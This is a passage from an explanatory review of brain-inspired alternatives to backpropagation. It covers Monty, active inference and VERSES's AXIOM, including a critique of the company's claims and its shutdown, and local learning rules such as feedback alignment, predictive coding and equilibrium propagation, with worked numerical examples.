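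To test continual learning, the team taught the objects one after another. Monty's accuracy on all the objects learned so far fell only slightly by the 77th, while the pretrained transformer suffered catastrophic forgetting. Part of the reason is that Monty adds a new reference frame for every object, so learning about a fork can't overwrite the model of a mug. To the objection that Monty is just using more storage, Leadholm and colleagues reply that it ended with about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million weights, and that an earlier model of this type resisted forgetting even with a fixed capacity. But a pretrained network with frozen weights could also avoid overwriting by storing a few examples of each object and comparing new images with them. That would have been a stronger baseline than a network retrained on one object at a time.

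Training the transformer from scratch took about 34,000 times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. The paper misprints this ratio, but its counts of images and passes imply it. Including pretraining, the pretrained transformer needed about 528 million times as many operations as Monty. That figure counts all of the pretraining toward one small task, although the same network can be used for many others. Adapting the pretrained transformer took 25 passes through the data, compared with 75 for training from scratch, so that step alone took about 11,000 times as many operations as training Monty.

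All of these comparisons come from Monty's developers and use a small benchmark that suits it. The objects were rigid and stood alone, a simulated camera measured depth, and the task rewarded knowing a shape from every side. Leadholm and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate Monty's abilities rather than to prove it superior to all other systems. They leave learning without labels, moving objects, and objects made of other objects to future work.

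The computation Monty needs to recognize an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects instead of 77, it would need about a thousand times as much. Leadholm and colleagues hope to avoid this by merging models and reusing parts, so that a mug and a jug could share one model of a handle.

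## Active inference and the company VERSES

Monty's method for choosing informative movements is separate from the rest of its learning. Active inference combines information and goals in a single quantity, so an agent picks actions that lead to outcomes it prefers, teach it something, or do both. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, developed the theory from his free energy principle. According to this principle, any system that maintains itself, from a cell to a person, behaves as if it were keeping its observations unsurprising. The company VERSES, where Friston was chief scientist, tried to build a commercial alternative to deep learning on the theory and gave up in June 2026.

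### Free energy as a bound on surprise

An active inference agent has a generative model, which gives the probability of each hidden state of the world and of each observation given that state. Suppose a new restaurant has either a skilled cook, who makes a good meal 90% of the time, or a poor one, who does so 30% of the time. If the agent considers both equally likely, the probability of a good meal under its model is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a good meal has a surprise of −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

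With two possible cooks, Bayes' rule easily gives the exact posterior. With many hidden states the exact calculation becomes impractical, so the agent adjusts an approximate belief, Q, to minimise the variational free energy:

F = average under Q of [ln Q(z) − ln P(o, z)]

Here o is the observation, z is the hidden state (which cook the restaurant has), and P(o, z) is the model's probability of both together. The same quantity can be written as

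F = KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z | o)] − ln P(o)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise and equals it only when Q is the exact posterior. If the agent kept its belief in the skilled cook at 50% after a good meal, F would be 0.655. Raising that belief to 75%, the exact posterior, lowers F to 0.511.

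### A choice between two restaurants

An agent that only avoided surprise might do best in a dark room where nothing happens. Active inference deals with this by representing the agent's preferences as a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the observations it prefers. An agent that prefers to be fed would then find an empty room surprising. As Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, the agent assumes it will reach its goals and infers which actions would most probably have led to them.

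To compare actions, the agent calculates the expected free energy of each:

G = − average of ln C(o) − average of KL[Q(z | o) ‖ Q(z)]

C(o) is the preference distribution, and both averages are over the observations the agent predicts for that action. The first term is low when the agent prefers the likely observations. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs. The agent favours actions with a low G.

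Suppose the alternative to the new restaurant is a familiar café that serves a good meal 70% of the time. The agent's preferences are 0.8 for a good meal and 0.2 for a bad one, so a good meal carries a penalty of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and a bad one −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The agent already knows the café's cook, so it would learn nothing from a meal there. At the new restaurant, a good meal would raise its belief in the skilled cook from 50% to 75%, an information gain of 0.131. A bad meal would lower it to 12.5%, a gain of 0.316. The probability of a good meal there is 0.6, so the expected information gain is 0.6 × 0.131 + 0.4 × 0.316 = 0.205.

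| | Chance of a good meal | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar café | 70% | 0.639 | 0 | 0.639 |
| New restaurant | 60% | 0.778 | 0.205 | 0.573 |

The agent tries the new restaurant even though it expects a slightly worse meal there. If the meal is bad, the restaurant's expected free energy rises to about 1.00 and the agent goes back to the café.

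The balance depends on the preferences the designer sets. If they are 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the café scores 1.39 and the restaurant 1.64, so the agent never explores. Active inference puts information and preferences on the same scale, but the designer still has to choose how strongly the agent avoids a bad meal.

### The missing derivation

Friston justifies expected free energy, G, by arguing that an agent that minimises free energy now must also act to minimise it in the future. Millidge and his co-authors question whether G follows from this argument. They think a natural extension of variational free energy into the future should still measure the mismatch between a posterior and the generative model, and still provide an upper bound on surprise. G instead uses the agent's belief before the observation, and it normally lies below the expected surprise, so reducing G doesn't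 guarantee that the surprise will fall. For the new restaurant, G is 0.573 and the expected surprise under the preferences is 0.778.

G plus the information gain does keep both properties. In the restaurant example, adding the gain back cancels the credit for information and leaves scores of 0.639 and 0.778, so the agent stays at the café. Millidge and colleagues conclude that exploration doesn't follow from minimising free energy, and that the information term is in G only because G is defined to include it.

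They propose a relatively simple substitute for G, the "free energy of the expected future", which measures the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and the futures it prefers. It has a clear justification and still includes an information term, but it can lead the agent to a different choice than G does. It scores the café 0.028 and the new restaurant 0.105, because it also gives credit for outcomes that remain unpredictable even when the agent knows the cook.

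Some of Friston's supporters derive expected free energy from the physics of systems in a steady state. Millidge and his co-authors reply that this still leaves the question of why an agent should minimise the physical quantity. An engineer could answer that a useful objective needs no derivation, and the critics agree that expected free energy may be useful. That defence is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that curiosity follows from first principles. The information term then resembles the exploration bonuses that reinforcement learning researchers already add by hand. The definition was still under discussion in 2025, when *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* distinguished the usual formula from the average variational free energy of future observations.

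### Can anything refute the free energy principle?

Critics also object that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable, because almost any system can be described as minimising some free energy. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) similarly warns that the lowest possible free energy equals the surprise by definition under exact inference, so this equality is not evidence that a real system has a generative model, updates beliefs or minimises free energy.

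Friston usually replies that the free energy principle is mathematical, like the principle of least action in physics, and that experiments can test the specific models people build with it. This is fair, but it means that the principle's generality is not evidence that a particular AI design will work.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), by Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, checked the principle's mathematics on simple linear systems and argued that its assumptions hold only for a narrow range of them. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accepted the results as accurate but denied that they undermine the principle. AI developers don't need to settle this dispute, because experiments can test the practical claim that active inference agents learn from less experience.

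### Active inference with and without gradients

Active inference specifies that an agent should minimise free energy, but not how. Many active inference agents are neural networks that do this by gradient descent. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), for example, applies the free energy of the expected future to reinforcement learning and uses neural networks as the agent's model of the world. Variational free energy is also a standard loss for training neural networks that generate images. An active inference agent is therefore an alternative to gradient descent only if it learns its model some other way.

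*AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins and colleagues at VERSES and several universities, describes an agent that learns simple video games from pixels without neural networks or gradients. The agent plans using expected free energy, which two of the paper's co-authors, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, have criticized.

### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM consists of four mixture models, which explain data by sorting them into groups. Each game frame has 210 by 160 pixels, and AXIOM describes each pixel by its colour and position.

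1. The slot model finds objects. Each slot is a soft-edged blob with a position, a colour, and a width and height, and AXIOM assigns every pixel to the slot that best explains it.
2. The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape. What AXIOM learns about one red ball then applies to every red ball.
3. The transition model holds a library of simple motions that all objects share. Each is a linear rule, such as "new position = old position + velocity" for a ball in flight. A bounce needs a different rule, so a complete path consists of several linear pieces.
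4. The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next and whether the player will score. Its groups combine facts such as an object's type and position, the distance to the nearest other object, the player's action and the reward. One group might represent a ball that is close to the paddle and about to bounce upwards.

AXIOM updates these models after every frame. The team chose probability distributions for which the best update has an exact formula, so learning mostly means revising counts and averages. If three of a group's first four examples came with a reward and the fifth did not, the estimated chance of a reward falls from 3/4 to 3/5 (ignoring the prior). AXIOM needs no gradients and doesn't store old frames to retrain on.

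The models also grow by adding new groups. AXIOM scores each new piece of data under every existing group and starts a new group if the best score is below a threshold. For example, if the existing motions give a movement log probabilities of −12 and −15 and the threshold is −9, AXIOM adds a new motion. A designer sets how readily each model grows and the maximum number of groups.

If the recurrent model only added groups, it would fill up with groups that each cover a single event. So every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging similar groups and keeps a merger if it lowers the expected free energy of the model's predictions about rewards and motions. If the player has lost points when balls landed at several places along the bottom of the screen, merging those events can produce the general rule that missing the ball is bad. Without merging, the total score fell sharply in some games, from 190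 to 45 in one called Gold and from 206 to 48 in one called Hunt.

AXIOM plans by simulating 64 to 512 possible futures and picking a sequence of actions predicted to yield high rewards and information about how objects interact. As written, the paper's planning formula would discourage exploration because its information term has the wrong sign, but the text and results describe an agent that seeks information.

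### The Gameworld 10k test

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, trains a neural network to predict how a game will unfold and uses those predictions to learn which actions score well. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") learns this without building a model of the game. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each of the ten games in Gameworld 10k. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs.

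| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without the information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

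AXIOM was far ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It came last in Cross and Drive according to the paper's own figures, although the paper says that AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game. AXIOM's lead over DreamerV3 in Bounce and Impact is small compared with the variation between runs.

In eight of the ten games, AXIOM scored higher on average when the team removed the information term (second column). This is awkward for the theory, because that term is supposed to be the main advantage of planning with expected free energy. Several of the differences are small, and exploration loses points early on that it might recover in a longer game. Still, most of AXIOM's success here must come from its model of objects, not from the information term.

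Heins and colleagues designed the games themselves, with help from a large language model. Every object is a shape of a single colour that moves smoothly and only occasionally affects another object. These conditions closely match the assumptions built into AXIOM. VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM 'Digital Brain'* lists them, including that objects keep moving in the same direction until they hit something and that an object whose colour changes has become a different object. When the researchers changed the colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types, and its score dipped before recovering.

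Simple graphics are a reasonable choice because they separate learning how a game works from learning to see. The neural networks improved with more than 10,000 steps, so the games weren't impossible for them. But they had to discover from scratch much of what AXIOM's designers had built into it, as in Vicarious's Breakout experiments. AXIOM goes further than the Schema Network by finding the objects in the pixels itself. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that people engineered AXIOM's core assumptions, and they leave more complex games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work.

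### "39 times faster"

Stockwatch's *Verses AI gives Google's DreamerV3 a rude awakening* (2025) carried the company's announcement that AXIOM learns 39 times faster than DreamerV3. That figure is the ratio of the processor times the two systems needed to reach what VERSES calls competent play, 0.16 hours for AXIOM and 6.23 hours for DreamerV3. AXIOM was faster because it took both fewer steps (3,175 compared with 24,207) and less time per step.

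The research paper's timings don't support such a large ratio. AXIOM took between 0.27 and 0.55 seconds per step for learning and planning together, so 3,175 steps would take between 0.24 and 0.49 hours. DreamerV3 would need about 7 hours at the speed given in the paper, which makes AXIOM roughly 14 to 30 times faster. VERSES may have used a planning setting that needs less computation to get its figure.

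The choice of rival matters even more. VERSES gives the time for BBF, also a deep learning system, as 0.58 hours. That is only 3.6 times AXIOM's, so a headline comparing the two would have claimed a much smaller advantage. BBF takes less time per step than AXIOM, though, at about 0.135 seconds, because it doesn't plan.

VERSES also said that a third party, the consulting firm Soothsayer Analytics, had validated the results. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on the same ten games. Their scores were close to the original paper's, and AXIOM took about half as long per step as DreamerV3. This is useful evidence that the code works as described, but the report includes no reruns of BBF and no games from outside VERSES. Its title page also lists VERSES as the employer of one of the three authors.

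In the rerun, AXIOM's advantage also depended on the score threshold used to define "competence". With one low threshold for all games, AXIOM needed 2,063 steps on average and DreamerV3 needed 2,067, though two of DreamerV3's ten runs at Jump never reached the threshold. With a separate, usually higher threshold for each game, AXIOM needed 2,902 steps on average, while DreamerV3 failed to reach the threshold in most of its runs at Fruits, Gold and Hunt. AXIOM clearly learns some of these games much faster, but no single multiple describes its advantage.

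### From an open letter to the end of research

VERSES made large claims well before AXIOM. On 19 December 2023 it published *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* in *The New York Times*, as Wright (2023) reported in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. VERSES said it qualified and claimed a breakthrough that allowed active inference agents to match and often surpass the best deep learning systems with far less data. In a press release the same day, VERSES (2023) said only that its agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" them. The AXIOM paper appeared 17 months later and reported results only on ten simple games.

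The company's main product was Genius, software for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. It launched Genius commercially in April 2025 for banks and asset managers. According to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), VERSES had revenue of $818,632 and a net loss of about $25 million in the nine months to the end of December 2025. It had $67,954 in cash at the end of that period.

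VERSES announced in January 2026 that it would cut its staff by about half, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI slashes work force in half* (2026). On 10 February the founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned for personal reasons, according to VERSES's *David T. Scott Appointed Interim CEO, Succeeding Gabriel René* (2026). More encouragingly, VERSES (2026) announced in April that a large investment firm had extended a consulting contract to test VERSES's models in the firm's work. VERSES had already built the firm an active inference model of financial markets.

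Two months later, on 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and that Friston had resigned. The president and the chief technology officer also left after disagreements with the board, including one over unpaid wages. VERSES also ended its work with the investment firm. On 9 July, VERSES (2026) announced that the chief financial officer had resigned on 26 June and the interim chief executive on 30 June.

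### What the failure says about the method

VERSES blamed a lack of capital, market conditions, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue. None of these shows that AXIOM's method doesn't work. Genius was a separate product, and AXIOM was due to be added only in later versions, so weak sales of Genius are little evidence of whether AXIOM works. With less than $70,000 in the bank, VERSES can't run the larger experiments that might have settled that question.

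But funding depends partly on evidence that a method works. Companies that train neural networks have also lost enormous sums, and investors kept funding them partly because larger networks kept getting better at tasks that outsiders could check. VERSES offered investors a claimed breakthrough, a benchmark of its own design and a few hundred thousand dollars of revenue per quarter. It didn't show that AXIOM could handle cluttered images, or games whose objects break its assumptions. If it had, it might have raised money more easily. The company's collapse is therefore weak evidence against the method, and the lack of results on harder problems is a better reason to doubt it.

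University research on active inference continues, and the 2026 paper on integrated information is a recent example. Before VERSES stopped, other organisations had taken up the theory, including the London start-up Stanhope AI and a laboratory at Eindhoven University of Technology that develops open-source software for this kind of inference. VERSES released AXIOM's code under an academic licence, so other researchers can test it on Atari games without waiting for a new company.

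## Biologically plausible learning rules

Active inference is a theory of what the brain optimises, but it doesn't explain how the brain could determine whether a given synapse should get stronger or weaker. Backpropagation solves that problem for artificial networks, but neuroscientists widely doubt that the brain could use it. Researchers have therefore looked for local learning rules, which change a connection using only signals available at that connection. Most of these rules keep the neural network and replace only backpropagation. The most accurate of them on large tasks compute nearly the same gradient as backpropagation by a different method.

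### Why backpropagation seems implausible in a brain

Consider a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear units. It computes hidden activity h = W₁x and output y = W₂h, and its error is e = y − t, where t is the desired output. With step size η, backpropagation makes these changes:

change in W₂ = −η e hᵀ

change in W₁ = −η (W₂ᵀe) xᵀ

The superscript T turns a matrix's rows into columns. A synapse could make the change in W₂ without much difficulty, because each weight changes in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other. The change in W₁ has the same form, except that the error at the hidden layer is W₂ᵀe, the output error sent backwards through W₂.

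Synapses carry signals in one direction, so to compute W₂ᵀe, a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that continue to match W₂ as it changes. Stephen Grossberg and Francis Crick raised this objection in the 1980s, and nobody has found a mechanism that copies strengths from one set of synapses to another.

Timing is also a problem for backpropagation. The network has to finish its forward pass, then send errors back while storing the earlier activity and keeping the errors from disturbing it. Early layers can't change until the later ones have passed their errors back. Innocenti (2025) points out in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* that each weight's update in a deep network depends on information from all the layers after it.

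These objections apply to backpropagation as engineers implement it. The cortex has many feedback connections, and in 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that the cortex might approximate backpropagation by using feedback to shift neurons' activity and learning from the resulting differences in activity.

### Feedback alignment

In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their rule, feedback alignment, replaces W₂ᵀ with a matrix B of random numbers that never changes:

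change in W₁ = −η (Be) xᵀ

A network with one hidden unit shows why this doesn't push the hidden layer's weights in random directions. The input is 1, the desired output is 1, the step size is 0.5 and the feedback weight is +1. The forward weight w₂ starts at −0.5, so the feedback has the wrong sign.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
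| 2 | 1.13 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Backpropagation would have lowered w₁ at the start, because w₂ was negative. Feedback alignment raises it, which makes the output worse for a while. But the larger hidden activity then pushes w₂ up until it is positive. The forward weight w₂ has then adapted to have the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback changes w₁ in the right direction from that point.

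The same thing happens with matrices. Each change in W₁ shifts the hidden activity by a multiple of −Be. The rule for W₂ multiplies the error by that activity, so W₂ picks up a component that resembles Bᵀ. After a while, Be points within 90 degrees of the true signal W₂ᵀe, and a small enough step in that direction reduces the error.

Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland introduced in the same year, sends the output error directly to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix. Each layer's error signal doesn't depend on the layer above it, so all the hidden layers can update at the same time.

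*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed feedback matrix works less well in deeper networks. In a network with nonlinear units, a hidden layer's effect on the output depends on the current activity, so the correct feedback differs from one input to the next, but a fixed matrix gives the same feedback for every input. This mismatch grows with the number of layers between a hidden unit and the output.

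### Rules that let the network settle

Predictive coding began as a theory of the retina and became a general theory of the cortex, closely related to Friston's free energy principle. In the version used for machine learning, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network has an energy equal to half the sum of the squared prediction errors. During training, the network fixes the input and the desired output, lets the hidden activity settle to the values with the lowest energy, and only then changes the weights. Each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error at one end and the activity at the other, so the update is local. Settling adds computation, typically about as many steps as the network has layers for every batch of examples. Predictive coding also still needs matching connections, because errors reach a hidden unit through the transposed forward weights.

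Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017 for any system that settles into a state of minimum energy. The system first settles freely. It then settles again with a small extra term, β times the cost of the output, which nudges the output towards the right answer. The slope for a weight is approximately

(energy slope after the nudge − energy slope before it) / β

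Each energy slope is local because it depends only on the states at the two ends of a connection. The method needs at least two settled states for each example, and the nudge has to be small enough for accuracy but large enough to have a measurable effect.

The one-unit network from the first section, with x = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 and a desired output of 4, allows a direct comparison. Treated as a predictive coding network, it has the energy ½(h − 2)² + ½(y − 3h)². If y is fixed at 4, the energy is lowest at h = 1.4, where the errors are h − 2 = −0.6 and y − 3h = −0.2.

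| Method | Slope for w₁ | Slope for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 12 | 4 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at 4 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.01 | 10.9 | 3.54 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.001 | 11.9 | 3.95 |
| Average of β = 0.01 and β = −0.01 | 12.1 | 4.06 |

Scellier and Bengio proved in general that equilibrium propagation's estimate approaches the true gradient as β shrinks. Nudging in both directions and averaging the two estimates cancels most of the remaining error. With β = 0.01, this cuts the error in the slope for w₁ from 9% to 1%.

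Standard predictive coding doesn't give the gradient here, because the ratio of the slopes is 4.3 instead of 3. Their size matters little, since a larger step size could make up for it. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that the two methods agree when prediction errors are small. For example, if the desired output were 5.9, close to the actual output of 6, the ratio would be 3.05.

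In 2022, Beren Millidge and colleagues found a stricter condition that works for any network. The errors become exactly those of backpropagation if every prediction, and every slope used to send errors back, stays at its forward-pass value while the errors settle. In the example, the errors settle at −6 and −2, which gives slopes of 12 and 4. But a brain would have to store the forward-pass values, which brings back the problem of timing.

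### Rules that give each layer its own goal

Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. Each layer learns a second function that estimates its own activity from the next layer's. In the example, dividing the desired output of 4 by w₂ = 3 gives a target of 1.33 for the hidden unit, and w₁ then changes to bring h closer to that target. Each layer's update uses only its own activity and target. However, the network must also learn the inverse functions, which are never perfect. If the learned inverse multiplied by 0.3 instead of a third, the target would be 1.2. Difference target propagation corrects for this by inverting both the desired and actual outputs and adding the difference to the current activity, which gives 2 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.4. In theory, target propagation is closer to a Gauss–Newton step, which uses information about curvature, than to a gradient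 step.

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) drops the backward pass. It runs the network once on "positive" data, such as an image with its correct label written into some of the pixels, and once on "negative" data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its weights to give the positive data high "goodness", measured by its squared activity, and the negative data low goodness. With a goodness threshold of 2, a layer whose goodness is 3 has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31 for positive data and ln(1 + e) = 1.31 for negative data. The calculation uses only the layer's own activity and weights. The drawbacks are that somebody has to design good negative data, and that early layers get no signal about what would be useful to later layers.

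Forward-forward uses gradients inside each layer, so it isn't strictly gradient-free, but it doesn't approximate the gradient of the whole network's error. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) classes feedback alignment and target propagation as approximations to that gradient, and equilibrium propagation as a different way to obtain it that is exact under certain conditions. It groups forward-forward separately, with rules that optimise an energy or a local measure of goodness.

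### Could the brain's rule be better than backpropagation?

Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 that differences from the true gradient, which have so far counted as errors, can be an advantage. They call the principle behind predictive coding "prospective configuration", because the neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent.

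In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but the smell is as strong as ever. The bear should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

Suppose that one hidden unit links the sight of the river to both expectations, and every weight and activity starts at 1. The correct values are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation reduces the weight into the hidden unit because that unit contributed to the wrong prediction of sound. It leaves the smell weight alone because the smell prediction was right. With a step size of 0.175, the expected sound falls to 0.68, but the smaller weight into the hidden unit also lowers the expected smell to 0.825.

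In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles at ⅔ before any weight changes. At that level the smell prediction is too low, which creates an error that raises the smell weight. With a step size of 0.45, the expected sound again falls to 0.68, but the expected smell falls only to 0.935. The bear makes the same progress on the new fact but loses much less of what it already knew.

This mechanism reduces interference, one reason networks forget. Song and colleagues also reported faster learning in several simulated tasks, including some in which examples arrive one at a time, and found that the principle reproduced patterns seen in human and animal learning experiments. The simulations used small networks.

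Innocenti, who did his doctorate on predictive coding, is more cautious. His analysis suggests that settling lets the network use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, which should help in principle. But he notes that the claimed advantages, such as faster training, "have not been consistently observed". The largest successes so far also give little support to prospective configuration, because researchers achieved them by making the rule as close to backpropagation as possible.

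### From failure on ImageNet to near-equality

In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested several of these rules on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Feedback alignment misclassified about 93% of the test images, and the versions of target propagation misclassified 98% or more. Backpropagation misclassified about 71% in a network of the same kind. Its error was high partly because the network, unlike a convolutional one, couldn't reuse the same weights across the image. This restriction was imposed because neurons have no way to share synapses. The gap between backpropagation and the other rules was still large enough to suggest that local rules worked only on easy problems.

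Depth was one obstacle, because activity in a deep predictive coding network tends to fade or explode as it passes through the layers. The energy also becomes steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so settling takes many small steps. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) dealt with the first problem by borrowing a scaling rule from ordinary deep learning. Shortcuts carry each layer's activity forward unchanged, and each layer's own contribution is divided by the square root of the number of layers, so it is about 11 times smaller in a 128-layer network.

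They trained networks with up to 128 hidden layers, and the deepest network had about 34 million weights. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST's handwritten digits within 5 passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, within 15. They chart the MNIST networks against the same networks trained by backpropagation and call the results competitive. The experiments show that deep networks can be trained this way, but they don't show that the depth is useful, because recognizing digits doesn't require 128 layers.

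Innocenti and colleagues also proved that their method computes the same gradients as backpropagation in linear networks that are much wider than they are deep. Their deepest network was far from meeting that condition, being only four times as wide as it was deep, and even in wide networks the match weakened during training. The method can therefore work without closely matching backpropagation's gradients, at least on easy tasks.

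*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) describes a 10-layer convolutional network trained on 1.28 million full-size images. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The best earlier result for equilibrium propagation was 30.0%, on versions of the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

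The 13.23% error rate is also below AlexNet's 15.3%, although AlexNet used an older design. The backpropagation baseline is the better comparison, and its error rate differs by only about one percentage point. On four smaller datasets, the two methods performed almost identically.

The choices that mattered most in Kerjan and colleagues' work were to nudge the output instead of fixing it at the right answer, and to nudge it in both directions. Nudging helped mainly because it let them use a better measure of error. When they nudged with the squared error, the advantage over fixing the output disappeared on the small ImageNet pictures. For a five-layer network, any nudging strength β between 0.0002 and 0.1 worked about equally well if the network had at least four settling steps. In this range the rule is close to gradient descent, so a network trained this way should learn much the same things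 as one trained with backpropagation, which matters for safety research that relies on gradients.

### Forward-forward and direct feedback

Forward-forward's accuracy has also improved, from about 59% to more than 91% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built one of the most accurate versions to find out how far the approach can go, and compared it with backpropagation using the same network, with seven convolutional layers, and the same training settings.

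| Dataset | Forward-forward | Backpropagation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.33% | 93.73% | 2.40 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 67.28% | 73.21% | 5.93 points |

The trend reversed on artificial data labelled by another neural network, where forward-forward was 0.23 points behind with 5 classes and 2.00 points ahead with 50. Chen concludes that tests on artificial data overstate what the method can do. Adding classes to the artificial data only added outputs, whereas adding classes of real photographs also required finer distinctions, such as between similar animals.

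Chen also describes a limit on accuracy with full-size images. His version scored 49.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while a network pretrained by backpropagation without labels scored 75.6%. This evidence is weaker because the second network was larger and had a different design. A rival forward-forward method from about the same time reached 73.01% on the same subset with another network, so the limit was probably specific to Chen's system and not general to the approach.

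Chen's test of memory use is more damaging to forward-forward. Its supporters expect it to need less memory than backpropagation because it doesn't have to store every layer's activity for a backward pass. On a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, Chen's version used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second. With the standard technique of splitting each batch, here in two, and adding up the gradients, backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second.

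In October 2026, Lin and colleagues brought direct feedback alignment closer to backpropagation. They replaced each layer's fixed random matrix with a small two-layer helper network that learns to predict the right answer from the layer's hidden activity. The helper's derivatives turn the output error into feedback for the layer, so the feedback can vary with the input. The table gives the share of full ImageNet test images that each network classified correctly with its first guess.

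| Method | Network | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | 10-layer convolutional | 66.19% | 67.65% |
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.20% | 69.22% |
| With helper networks (Lin and colleagues) | ResNet-32 | 61.28% | 69.22% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Small vision transformer | 0.72% | 73.58% |
| With helper networks (Lin and colleagues) | Small vision transformer | 66.27% | 73.58% |

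The improvement is large, especially for the transformer, which barely learned anything with random feedback. But Lin and colleagues divided each network into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each block, so the new feedback replaced backpropagation only at the boundaries. A ResNet-32 did worse when they divided it into more blocks, scoring 67.98% on CIFAR-100 with backpropagation, 55.38% with four blocks and 50.45% with 16. The helper networks also learn by gradient descent.

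In return, the layers can update in parallel. Lin and colleagues estimate that the backward computation for a ResNet-32 would take 0.78 milliseconds instead of 3.45 if the hardware runs all the blocks at once. They also compared recurrent networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. At high accuracy, the networks trained with the new rule resembled the recordings more closely than those trained by backpropagation. This is weak evidence about how the brain learns, since it comes from one dataset and three training runs.

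### Generating images, and the lack of a language model

The largest network trained by one of these rules in recent work is an image generator with 50 million weights. *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026) trained it on CIFAR-10 by equilibrium propagation. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower when they are more alike. Gower's generator scored 3.64, and the same design trained by backpropagation scored 3.54. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

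The weight updates were almost identical to backpropagation's, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Part of the training also needed sample images from the generator, and Gower produced these with an ordinary copy of the network to save computation. No gradient for the weights passed through the copy.

None of these experiments trained a language model. In 2020 Julien Launay and colleagues used direct feedback alignment to train a transformer on text, but it predicted text clearly worse than the same network trained by backpropagation. No local rule appears to have produced a competitive language model since. Al Mubasher and Awad found in August 2026 that the largest demonstrated systems still depend on backpropagation or methods closely derived from it. The October results fit that pattern, since the networks that came closest to the baseline were those that followed the gradient most closely.

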